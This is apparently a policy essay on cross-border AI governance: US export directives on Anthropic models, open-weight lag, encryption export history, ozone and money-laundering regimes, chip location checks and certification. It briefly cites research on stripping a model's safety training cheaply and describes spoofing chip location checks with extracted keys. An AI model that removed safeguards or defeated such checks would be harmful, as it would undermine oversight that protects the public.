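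Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) doubted that the directive would last if Anthropic challenged it in court. Anthropic complied, but one of its customers, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the directive a week later.

In the letter of 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that a licence was no longer required. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that the letter relied on commitments by Anthropic to look for and report security risks, work with the government on the release of current and future models, and disclose malicious use. Commerce reserved the right to bring the requirement back. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

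American officials thus gained a say over future releases without a statute or a court ruling. They also changed the product for users everywhere, because Anthropic did not offer a version with the old filter abroad.

### Who can switch a model off

The directive took effect quickly. The Commerce Department had spent more than two years on Megaspeed, whose chips were abroad. With Fable, it sent one letter to one company, and hundreds of millions of people lost access within hours. It didn't need customs officers or help from another government.

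Anthropic had good reasons to obey an order that it might have defeated in court. It had just filed plans to sell shares to the public, according to the German broadcaster DW, and was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

Allied governments had no comparable power. Two days after the order, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said, "It is never a good idea to have one option," according to Gillies and Ma's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026). He said nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be wrong not to diversify. European politicians who agree on little else, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, joined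 calls for AI sovereignty (AI Frontiers, *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, 2026), which in practice means not depending on a foreign government's permission.

The loss was modest, since Anthropic's older models stayed available and the shutdown lasted 18 days. The wish for independence predated the directive. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that the European Union had launched an initiative earlier that month to rely less on foreign technology. Brookings, a Washington think tank, argued that the directive deepened an existing distrust of American technology and undercut the administration's own programme to export it.

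The order also harmed security. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, but the order, taken literally, shut out its staff along with everyone else who was not American. More than 100 security researchers publicly objected that the ban was hindering defensive work.

Any country can stop a hosted model from serving its own residents, as Italy did with ChatGPT. Only the company's home state can stop it everywhere, and no other state can make the company keep serving that state's residents. Even the EU AI Act does not let the Commission order a company to stay. Hosting the model locally does not help much. If an American model runs in a data centre in Frankfurt, German officials would have to seize the copy of the weights there from a company that also answers to the US government, and the copy may be encrypted with keys they do not have.

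A hospital that ran an open-weight model on its own servers kept its access during the June shutdown. Each time the United States cuts off access to its models, it therefore makes open-weight models, including Chinese ones, more attractive to other countries. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, wrote that Chinese competitors gained ground during the shutdown.

### Open weights and how far they lag

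Once a developer has published a model's weights, a state can control only the uses within its reach. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data through its chatbot. The underlying model's weights stayed online, and companies elsewhere soon offered the model from their own servers. An Italian regulator could still inspect a bank in Milan that used the model, but had no power over a user in Lagos.

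The developer also loses control of a model once its weights are released. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese researchers, some at an institution under the Chinese military, had adapted one for intelligence work. Users can also remove the safeguards built into a model. *BadLlama* (Gade and colleagues, 2023) describes how a small team did this to one of Meta's models for less than $200.

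For dangerous capabilities, much then depends on how long open models take to match closed ones. In November 2024, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it put the average lag at about three months. In January 2026, it used the same index to estimate that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Seven months may be the better guide because the leading open models are now mostly Chinese. None of these estimates covers models released in the second half of 2026.

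The lag is probably longer in practice than on tests. Developers can train a model to do well on well-known tests, and distillation copies some skills better than others. Epoch AI also compared publicly available models, whereas Anthropic had announced an earlier version of Mythos in April 2026 and released it only to selected customers. If Anthropic's account is right, however, Kimi K2.7 reproduced everything in the Amazon report, so there was no lag on those tasks for the directive to preserve. The flaws in the report were simple, so this does not show that Kimi K2.7 is equal to Mythos.

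Even where the directive did hold back something new, it gained little time, because eighteen days is a fifth of a three-month lag and less than a tenth of a seven-month one.

Most strong open-weight models come from China and the United States. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and American ones include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Mistral in France is the main exception. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese models accounted for about 17% of downloads from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, in the year to August 2025, and American models for just under 16%. The rest were of models from other countries and versions adapted by individuals and groups with no clear country of origin. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since a company may download a model once and serve millions of people with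 it, while an automated system may download the same file every night.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to restrict exports of powerful software. Until 1996 it classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies could readily export mass-market programs only if they used short keys, usually of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message encrypted by the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

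Strong encryption was leaving the United States despite export controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies were soon abroad. Federal investigators spent three years on the case and closed it without charges. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology later offered PGP for download to people who said they were in the United States or Canada and entitled to have it. Like asking Fable's users for their nationality, this was an unreliable check. The controls did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters published the source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages to rebuild the program.

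From the end of 1996, the government let companies export somewhat stronger encryption products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover users' keys. The executive order behind this change still appears among the legal authorities for the regulations that BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* amended in 2025. Few customers wanted a product that could let the American government read their data. A team at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries in 1999, so American firms could argue that the controls reduced their sales without keeping encryption from anyone. In the same year, a federal appeals court panel ruled in favor of the mathematician Daniel Bernstein that the controls on source code violated the freedom of speech. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but in January 2000 the government dropped most of the restrictions.

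The export controls on encryption had some effect. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser, and for several years foreigners got the weak version. Some Americans did too, because companies found it cheaper to sell one product everywhere. Anyone who seriously wanted strong encryption could get it, so the rule mainly affected people with little need for secrecy. It also left a security flaw. In 2015 researchers found that they could still make many websites use the old export-grade keys.

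People who think weights cannot be governed often cite this history, and it supports them on one point, which is that a state cannot recall a published file. In other ways weights are different:

The controls on encryption were an attempt to contain an idea, since a good programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics in a few weeks. To produce the weights of a frontier model, a developer has to train it, which takes thousands of chips and a great deal of money, and only a few companies can do that.

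PGP also ran on any home computer, while a model with a trillion parameters needs machines that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Controls that only delayed the spread of a good cipher achieved little because the cipher stayed good for decades, whereas a model falls behind within a year. Delaying a model's release by six months may be worth it if software companies use those months to fix the flaws it can find.

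The legal position may also differ for model weights. Bernstein won because programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas, whereas nobody reads weights. The Legion Legaltech lawsuit argued that Fable was protected "informational material", but American courts have hardly begun to consider whether weights count as speech.

### What states can still govern

A few companies decide whether to publish model weights, and each is subject to the laws of its home state. OpenAI delayed its open-weight models in the summer of 2025 for more safety tests, and trained a version to be as harmful as possible before deciding that it could release them. OpenAI took these steps voluntarily, but a law could require them. China has similar means of controlling releases. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to its export control list, which complicated the sale of TikTok.

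Any one of perhaps a dozen developers can spread a dangerous capability by openly releasing a model, so preventing its spread requires restraining all of them. The United States and China have authority over almost all of these developers, whereas chip smugglers can look for gaps in enforcement across dozens of countries. If both governments wanted to keep a certain kind of model unpublished, they could very likely do so for some time. So far, China has mostly encouraged open release, which wins its companies foreign users they don't have enough chips to serve themselves. A rule in the United States alone would leave the world's supply of open models to Chinese developers.

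Most people get open models from Hugging Face, an American company, or from ModelScope, which Alibaba runs. These sites can remove a published model on request, but copies remain elsewhere. When the company Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model, from Hugging Face in 2024, users quickly put copies back. Removal works better against casual users than determined ones, as the encryption controls did. It may be worthwhile for tools that make sexual images of real people, where much of the harm comes from casual users, but much less so for a model that can design a pathogen.

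Someone who has the file still needs chips to run it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights needs at least 13 of them:

1,000 / 80 = 12.5

In practice that means two servers of eight chips each, which cost about $600,000 at the price used earlier. A criminal gang can afford that, though a school pupil cannot, and the gang can also rent the chips by the hour. The limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies does not prevent this, because it allows 758 H100s without a licence, enough to run 47 copies of the model. Storing each parameter in half a byte would nearly double the number of copies.

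The hardware requirement constrains large-scale use more than small-scale use. Running one copy to search for flaws in a particular company's software takes two servers. Offering the model to 50 million people, or running 100,000 automated attackers at once, takes a large data centre, whose owner and location authorities can identify. But the requirement falls over time. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models able to run on a single consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within about a year. If that continues, a capability that requires $600,000 of servers today may soon run on a gaming computer, leaving governments to rely on ordinary laws against misuse.

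Model weights can be governed across borders before release, when a handful of companies and two governments have nearly all the control. Once the weights are public, nobody can govern the file across borders, or any individual user who has a copy. Countries without frontier developers have no part in the decision to release them. These countries can set rules for the banks and hospitals that use a model. They can also keep an open model on their own servers in case the home state of a hosted model switches it off, but only if someone else has published the open model's weights.

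## Whether missing enforcement capacity can be supplied from outside

Outsiders can supply some parts of enforcement capacity much more easily than others. Foreign governments can pay for inspectors and scanners, and a foreign company can design a product that reports its own location. But normally only a country's own police can make arrests there, and only its own government can order them to. The ozone treaty, the campaign against money laundering, a UN resolution on weapons smuggling and the new location checks on AI chips each rely on a different kind of outside help.

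### Paying countries to comply: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. Few companies made CFCs, so they suited input control. But China and India were expanding production and had little reason to pay to fix a problem that rich countries had mostly caused.

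The Montreal Protocol eventually gave developing countries until 2010 to stop using CFCs and rich ones until 1996. Since 1991 richer countries have paid more than $4 billion into a Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra cost of changing over, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. The fund also pays for ozone offices in more than 140 developing countries. Their staff collect trade figures and help run the controls, so some of the money pays directly for enforcement capacity.

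The Montreal Protocol's trade measures gave countries an economic reason to join. Members could not import CFCs from non-members from 1990 or export CFCs to them from 1993, and the treaty also restricted trade in products containing CFCs. South Korea, which made CFCs and exported cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992. Duncan Brack's *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996) counts South Korea among the countries that joined partly because of these measures.

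Smuggling grew in the mid-1990s, when rich countries had almost stopped making CFCs but millions of older car air conditioners still needed them. Smugglers declared new CFCs as recycled ones, which were still legal to trade, or as goods passing through Miami on their way to Latin America. Estimates of the illegal trade were around 20,000 tonnes a year or more, compared with world production of about a million tonnes in the late 1980s. In 1997 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to license imports and exports, so that officials could compare one country's reported exports with another's reported imports.

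Much of the smuggled supply came from Russia, which had missed its deadline for closing its factories. Donor governments paid for the closures through the World Bank, and Russian production ended in 2000. That was probably much cheaper than searching every port for the chemicals.

Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty, and the parties have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it originally covered. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level around 2040. This success was only partly due to the fund and the trade measures. Chemical companies were also able to develop substitutes at a tolerable cost, and the American government thought the benefits to the United States alone justified the treaty.

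The worst known breach took place in a country with plenty of enforcement capacity. By 2010 the members were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, a chemical used to make foam. In 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions had been about 13,000 tonnes a year higher since 2012, a rise of roughly 25%. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted foam makers in China, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11. In 2019, Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. They could not locate the rest because large parts of the world had no suitable monitoring stations nearby.

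The Multilateral Fund had agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories. China closed them, but CFC-11 was cheaper than the substitutes, so illegal producers could still find customers. Scientists exposed the problem with measurements that did not depend on what any government reported, though this took them more than five years. The Chinese authorities then inspected foam makers across the country, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. More money for China would probably not have exposed the problem.

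CFC-11 spreads through the air, so a station in Hawaii can detect emissions from a factory in Shandong. AI chips and rented computing power leave no such trace.

### Public lists: the campaign against money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7, a group of large rich economies, founded it in 1989. It cannot fine anyone, but teams of foreign officials review each country's laws and, since 2013, have also rated how well the country achieves eleven outcomes, such as convicting money launderers.

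The FATF puts a country with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" if the country agrees to fix them by a deadline. The worst cases go on a "black list", which in October 2026 consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. American law, not the FATF, determines what an American bank must do about a listed country, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). Banks are still often more cautious with customers from grey-listed countries. In an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

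This pressure has been much better at producing laws than results. According to the Australian trade publication FST, the FATF found that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented its recommendations, up from 36% a decade earlier. But in October 2026 the FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the world's least developed countries were rated as having low effectiveness (The Tribune, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*).

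These two figures are not directly comparable, because the 76% comes from an older report on laws in all countries and the 84% covers results in the poorest ones only. But the gap is not confined to poor countries. Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance* reports that 69% of all the jurisdictions the FATF had assessed had major or structural deficiencies in prosecuting terrorist financing. (A country with no terrorist financing to prosecute would also have few convictions, which makes this outcome hard to rate.)

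Some countries have tried to avoid supervising cryptocurrency firms by banning them outright, but the FATF found that these countries still struggle to identify and punish firms that ignore the ban. A ban, like a licensing law, requires officials to find violators.

The FATF has responded by demanding evidence of enforcement. In February 2026, it asked Bolivia to supervise estate agents and lawyers, punish companies that conceal their owners, and investigate and prosecute more cases (*Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*, 2026). Before removing a country from its increased monitoring list, the FATF sends a team to check that the reforms are working.

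Outside pressure can get a poor country to enforce more, at least while it is under review. Côte d'Ivoire is one of the better examples. The FATF put it on its grey list in October 2024 and removed it two years later. In between, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026), the country strengthened bank supervision, improved access to information about who owns companies, and prosecuted more cases. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, one of the least developed countries, left the list on the same day after four years. Nobody has shown that either country now has less money laundering.

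In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman describe the best test of what firms actually do. Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails asking firms in 182 countries to set up companies for them. International standards required the firms to check their customers' identity, but nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper documents. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. The havens had been under pressure for years and could lose much of their business, whereas nobody could cut the United States off from the world's banks.

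### A duty to pass laws: Resolution 1540

In October 2003, Western governments had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy on its way to Libya. The ship was carrying parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. The parts came from A.Q. Khan's network, which also supplied Iran and North Korea. A Malaysian factory, Scomi Precision Engineering, had made them for a buyer in Dubai, and the shipments went through Dubai under harmless descriptions.

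The network took advantage of gaps in the law as well as weak policing. Malaysia had no comprehensive law on exporting such goods. Its police accepted the company's explanation that it thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and the company faced no charges. The police detained B.S.A. Tahir, the middleman who had arranged the contract, under a security law that allowed detention without trial.

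In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have effective laws against helping terrorists and other non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also control exports, transit and re-exports of related goods. A committee, which cannot punish states that do nothing, collects reports from governments and matches those that ask for help with those that offer it.

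The United Arab Emirates passed an export control law in 2007. Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act in April 2010, shortly before its prime minister went to a nuclear security summit in Washington. It is hard to tell how much the resolution contributed to these laws, because the United States was also threatening countries on Khan's routes with stricter licensing. Malaysia acted six years after the resolution, which suggests that its government was not eager to pass a law. Indonesia had the same legal duty, but nearly twenty years later it still earned fewer than half of the points for legislation in the Peddling Peril Index.

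Still, the law turned out to be useful for the chip permits of 2025, though it was not written with them in mind. An international duty can evidently help create legal authority, which is only one part of enforcement capacity.

### Location checks in the chip itself

Information is another part, and a chip that reports its own location could supply some of it without relying on a customs officer. The usual method is to measure how long the chip takes to answer a message. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key that identifies that particular chip and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer takes time t and light travels at speed c, the distance d between the chip and the landmark satisfies

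d ≤ ct/2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows for a distance of at most 150 kilometres. If a landmark in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in 6 milliseconds, the chip must be within 900 kilometres. That rules out China, since Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometres away.

A quick answer proves that the chip is near, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, because the message may have taken an indirect route or waited in a queue. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) cites research that found about 5 milliseconds of extra delay at the edge of the network, which would raise the upper limit on the chip's distance by 750 kilometres. This hardly matters in Singapore, but a landmark in Hanoi that received the same 6-millisecond answer could not rule out that the chip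 was in Guangzhou, about 800 kilometres away.

More landmarks narrow down the location, since a chip has to be within range of all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how a verifier can also compare the delays with historical data to estimate the most likely location. This is more precise than relying only on the limit set by the speed of light, but less secure, because it assumes the network is behaving as usual. An unusually direct private line could make a chip seem closer than it is. The best accuracy is about 20 miles (32 kilometres), according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell most countries apart, but not to tell Hong Kong from Shenzhen.

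In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate that the chip's software would cost less than $1 million to write and that the landmarks would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million is less than 3% of the budget BIS requested for 2027, and they expect chip makers to pay. They consider the method possible within about a year and report that a rudimentary version already exists for the H100. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an estimate of two to four years. The estimates may differ partly because an agreement between rivals needs better protection against tampering than a check on ordinary customers does.

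In the Supermicro case, the dummy servers could not have responded to a landmark. If the buyer had been required to connect its servers within, say, 30 days, the missing responses would have signaled a problem months before the December inspection. But the method cannot locate a chip in a crate, so it would not have stopped the shipments to China. It also requires a list of the chips that should be responding, because a smuggled chip can stay offline and still be used to train models.

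Someone then has to find out why a chip is silent. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using location checks to decide where to send inspectors. They also propose asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to an American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. If a share f of the chips is missing, the chance that n requests include at least one missing chip is roughly

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At Megaspeed, where Nvidia could not account for about 37% of the chips, five requests to send back a randomly chosen chip would have had a 90% chance of including a missing one. If only 5% of the chips were missing, it would take 45 requests to reach the same chance. Owners already replace a few faulty chips every year, so sending one back is a small burden, although a lawful owner could refuse a foreign official unless the sales contract or licence required compliance.

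### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia

Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, but had not yet voted on the latest one.

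Accounts of the Chip Security Act differ on whether it requires location checks. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a congressional committee's press release, reports that it does. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that it does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown. The difference is largely explained by the text approved in March, which gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether someone has diverted a chip. Location signals are only one of the permitted mechanisms, which also include regular audits.

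Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the act calls for "periodic" audits, not random ones. An owner who knows the date can prepare, as the Supermicro defendants allegedly did. The Commerce Department could solve the problem by requiring surprise visits, but it could also satisfy the act with something much weaker.

In March 2026 an industry group to which Nvidia belongs opposed the act's tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a physicist and one of the act's sponsors, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's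 Doubts* (2026).

On 30 November, the day before its chief executive was due to face questions in Congress, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. A program on the customer's servers sends operating data to a service that Nvidia runs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software assesses location partly from communication delays. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software supports the generation of chips that includes the H100 but can cryptographically confirm the identity only of newer chips.

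The software covers more than 100,000 chips. ChinaTalk estimates that if they were all B200s, they would have about 1% of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia has not said when the requirement begins and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, has not disclosed any penalties. It can penalize a customer by refusing to sell it more chips.

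### Who should be able to track a chip

The main reliability problem is that someone could extract a chip's secret key and use it on another machine near the landmark to answer for the chip while it is in China. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends stronger physical protection for the key, but this would have to be built into new chips. The millions already in use can get only a software update. Smugglers with a few dozen chips probably wouldn't bother to extract the keys, but a state-backed buyer with thousands might.

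Critics also worry that any channel for checking a chip also lets outsiders into it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, and mentioned American proposals for tracking chips. Nvidia denied having any backdoors, and its chief security officer argued that a remote off switch would help hackers. A chip that only answers messages is much less dangerous than one that outsiders can disable. But without an off switch, a check only gives officials information, so they still need someone who can act against the violator.

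The sovereignty objection is harder to answer with better engineering. Fleet Intelligence sends data about data centres in Malaysia to an American company, which will use it in American government inspections. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* offers a partial solution, in which the chip works out its own position and proves only that it is inside a permitted area. This protects the owner's privacy, but the American government would still decide which areas are permitted.

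Sharing the results with the host country would be fairer. Nvidia could give Malaysia's trade minister a regular record of which chips have stopped responding, which would be more useful than the list of buyers he asked for. Malaysian police could then search the building. Neither the list nor the record would identify a Chinese company renting chips that had never moved.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

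*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, meaning states or other territories with their own regulators. To qualify, a jurisdiction would have to adopt minimum standards and show that it can enforce them. Members would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to export chips to those jurisdictions.

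One version of the standards would require a licence for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European threshold, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 suitable chips. The organisation would audit governments, and governments would supervise companies. Civil aviation already works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how each country oversees its airlines, and the United States can refuse entry to airlines from countries whose oversight is inadequate.

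The argument has five main premises:

1. The dangers of AI cross borders, so weak rules in one country can harm people in others.
2. The leading AI countries will regulate their own developers.
3. Enough governments can agree on minimum standards.
4. Outside reviewers can tell whether a government enforces them.
5. For most countries, losing access to the members' markets and chips would cost more than complying.

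Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second looked more plausible in 2023, when Trager and colleagues expected licensing or something close to it to emerge within a few years. By late 2026 the EU and California had binding rules for developers of the largest models, but neither required a licence to train one. Agreeing on standards is also hard if the United States and China each suspect the other of using inspections to learn its companies' secrets, a problem Trager and colleagues discuss at length.

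The FATF's record gives some support to the fourth premise, since its reviewers evidently notice when laws are not working. But they have thirty years' experience and can look at prosecutions and bank records, whereas reviewers of AI regulation would have very few cases to examine for some time.

The fifth premise is strong for chips, because members could withhold them. It is weaker for imports, because a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified AI model to design a car. The Montreal Protocol's members had a similar problem with products made using CFCs but not containing them, such as some electronics, and decided in 1993 that restricting trade in them was not feasible.

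Trager and colleagues also propose a way to stop members from leaving enforcement to each other. To keep its certificate, each member would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law. Punishing an outsider usually takes a political decision, which governments tend to put off. Under this proposal, the restrictions would apply automatically, and governments would have to act together to avoid them. But if one large market left, others might follow, since the restrictions would then cost them more and achieve less.

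### The nuclear comparison

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the most advanced AI might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA sends its own inspectors to check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and it can refer violations to the UN Security Council. The comparison is attractive because these inspections can give outsiders some confidence in a country's compliance even if its own regulator is weak.

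Trager and colleagues give several reasons for not modeling an AI agency on the IAEA. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA verifies only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons, but an AI agency would be most useful in the countries with the most advanced developers, which are the least likely to admit foreign inspectors. The Security Council is slow and political. Its permanent members share an interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons, but have no equally clear common interest in AI. An inspector who learns how a company trains its models could also take the method home.

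AI also differs from nuclear material in what inspectors can count. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and its inspectors can weigh the plutonium and seal the container. Inspectors could do something similar with chips, but not with model weights, because sealing one copy would not show whether others exist. Amir's objection that AI lacks the physical leverage of nuclear control is therefore much stronger for finished models than for training.

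Even with physical material to track, IAEA inspectors in Iraq concentrated on the sites the country had declared and missed a secret weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. Avellar and Grunewald describe how the agency then began to consider each state's capabilities as a whole. It also became willing to use intelligence from its members. An AI inspectorate that visited only registered data centres could miss unregistered ones in the same way.

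Mauricio Baker is more optimistic in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He concludes that verifying rules on AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips need not be harder than problems arms control has already handled, given certain preparations. These include secure ways to check hardware without revealing secrets, and an incomplete inspection system that states can expand quickly once they want to. Baker and Trager's team disagree less than their choice of models suggests, because Baker asks whether inspectors could detect violations if governments let them in, while Trager and colleagues doubt that the leading governments would admit them.

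### Whom certification would favour

Poorer countries have long complained that international standards reward governments that can already meet them. Part of the reason is that a regulator has fixed costs. Suppose a credible AI inspectorate costs $20 million a year in any country. A large country that gains $2 billion a year from access to the members' chips and markets would spend 1% of that gain on the inspectorate. A small country that gains only $15 million would spend more than certification is worth, so staying out is rational even if its government supports the rules.

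Trager and colleagues accept that less developed states could not build such an agency themselves. They propose that the international organisation monitor companies on behalf of any state that asks. If it charged the small country $2 million, joining would be worthwhile. Aviation offers some evidence that this kind of help works. A 2016 audit found a serious safety concern in Kyrgyzstan, which the country resolved after experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there.

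Under the proposal, though, the state would still have to impose the penalties. Visiting experts can inspect a data centre in Kyrgyzstan and report their findings, but a Kyrgyz court has to fine the owner, who may be politically connected. If the court doesn't, the organisation can only withdraw the certificate, which also harms every hospital and university in the country that needs the chips.

In October 2026 the FATF agreed to tailor its assessments of low-capacity countries to focus on the most useful reforms, while keeping its standards the same, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). This makes sense for money laundering, because poor countries' banks handle a small share of the world's money. It would be risky for AI chips, because easier terms would attract smugglers. The Montreal Protocol's approach of giving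 poor countries more time and paying their costs seems better suited to chips, provided that these countries can import only a small number until their controls work.

The United States already runs a one-sided version of certification, since the Bureau of Industry and Security weighs a country's export controls when it reviews chip licences. If an independent body certified countries against published criteria, Singapore or Malaysia would at least know what it had to do, and could appeal if it met the criteria and was still refused. Washington would lose some freedom to favour friends such as the Emirates, and it has little reason to accept that while American law determines who receives the best chips.
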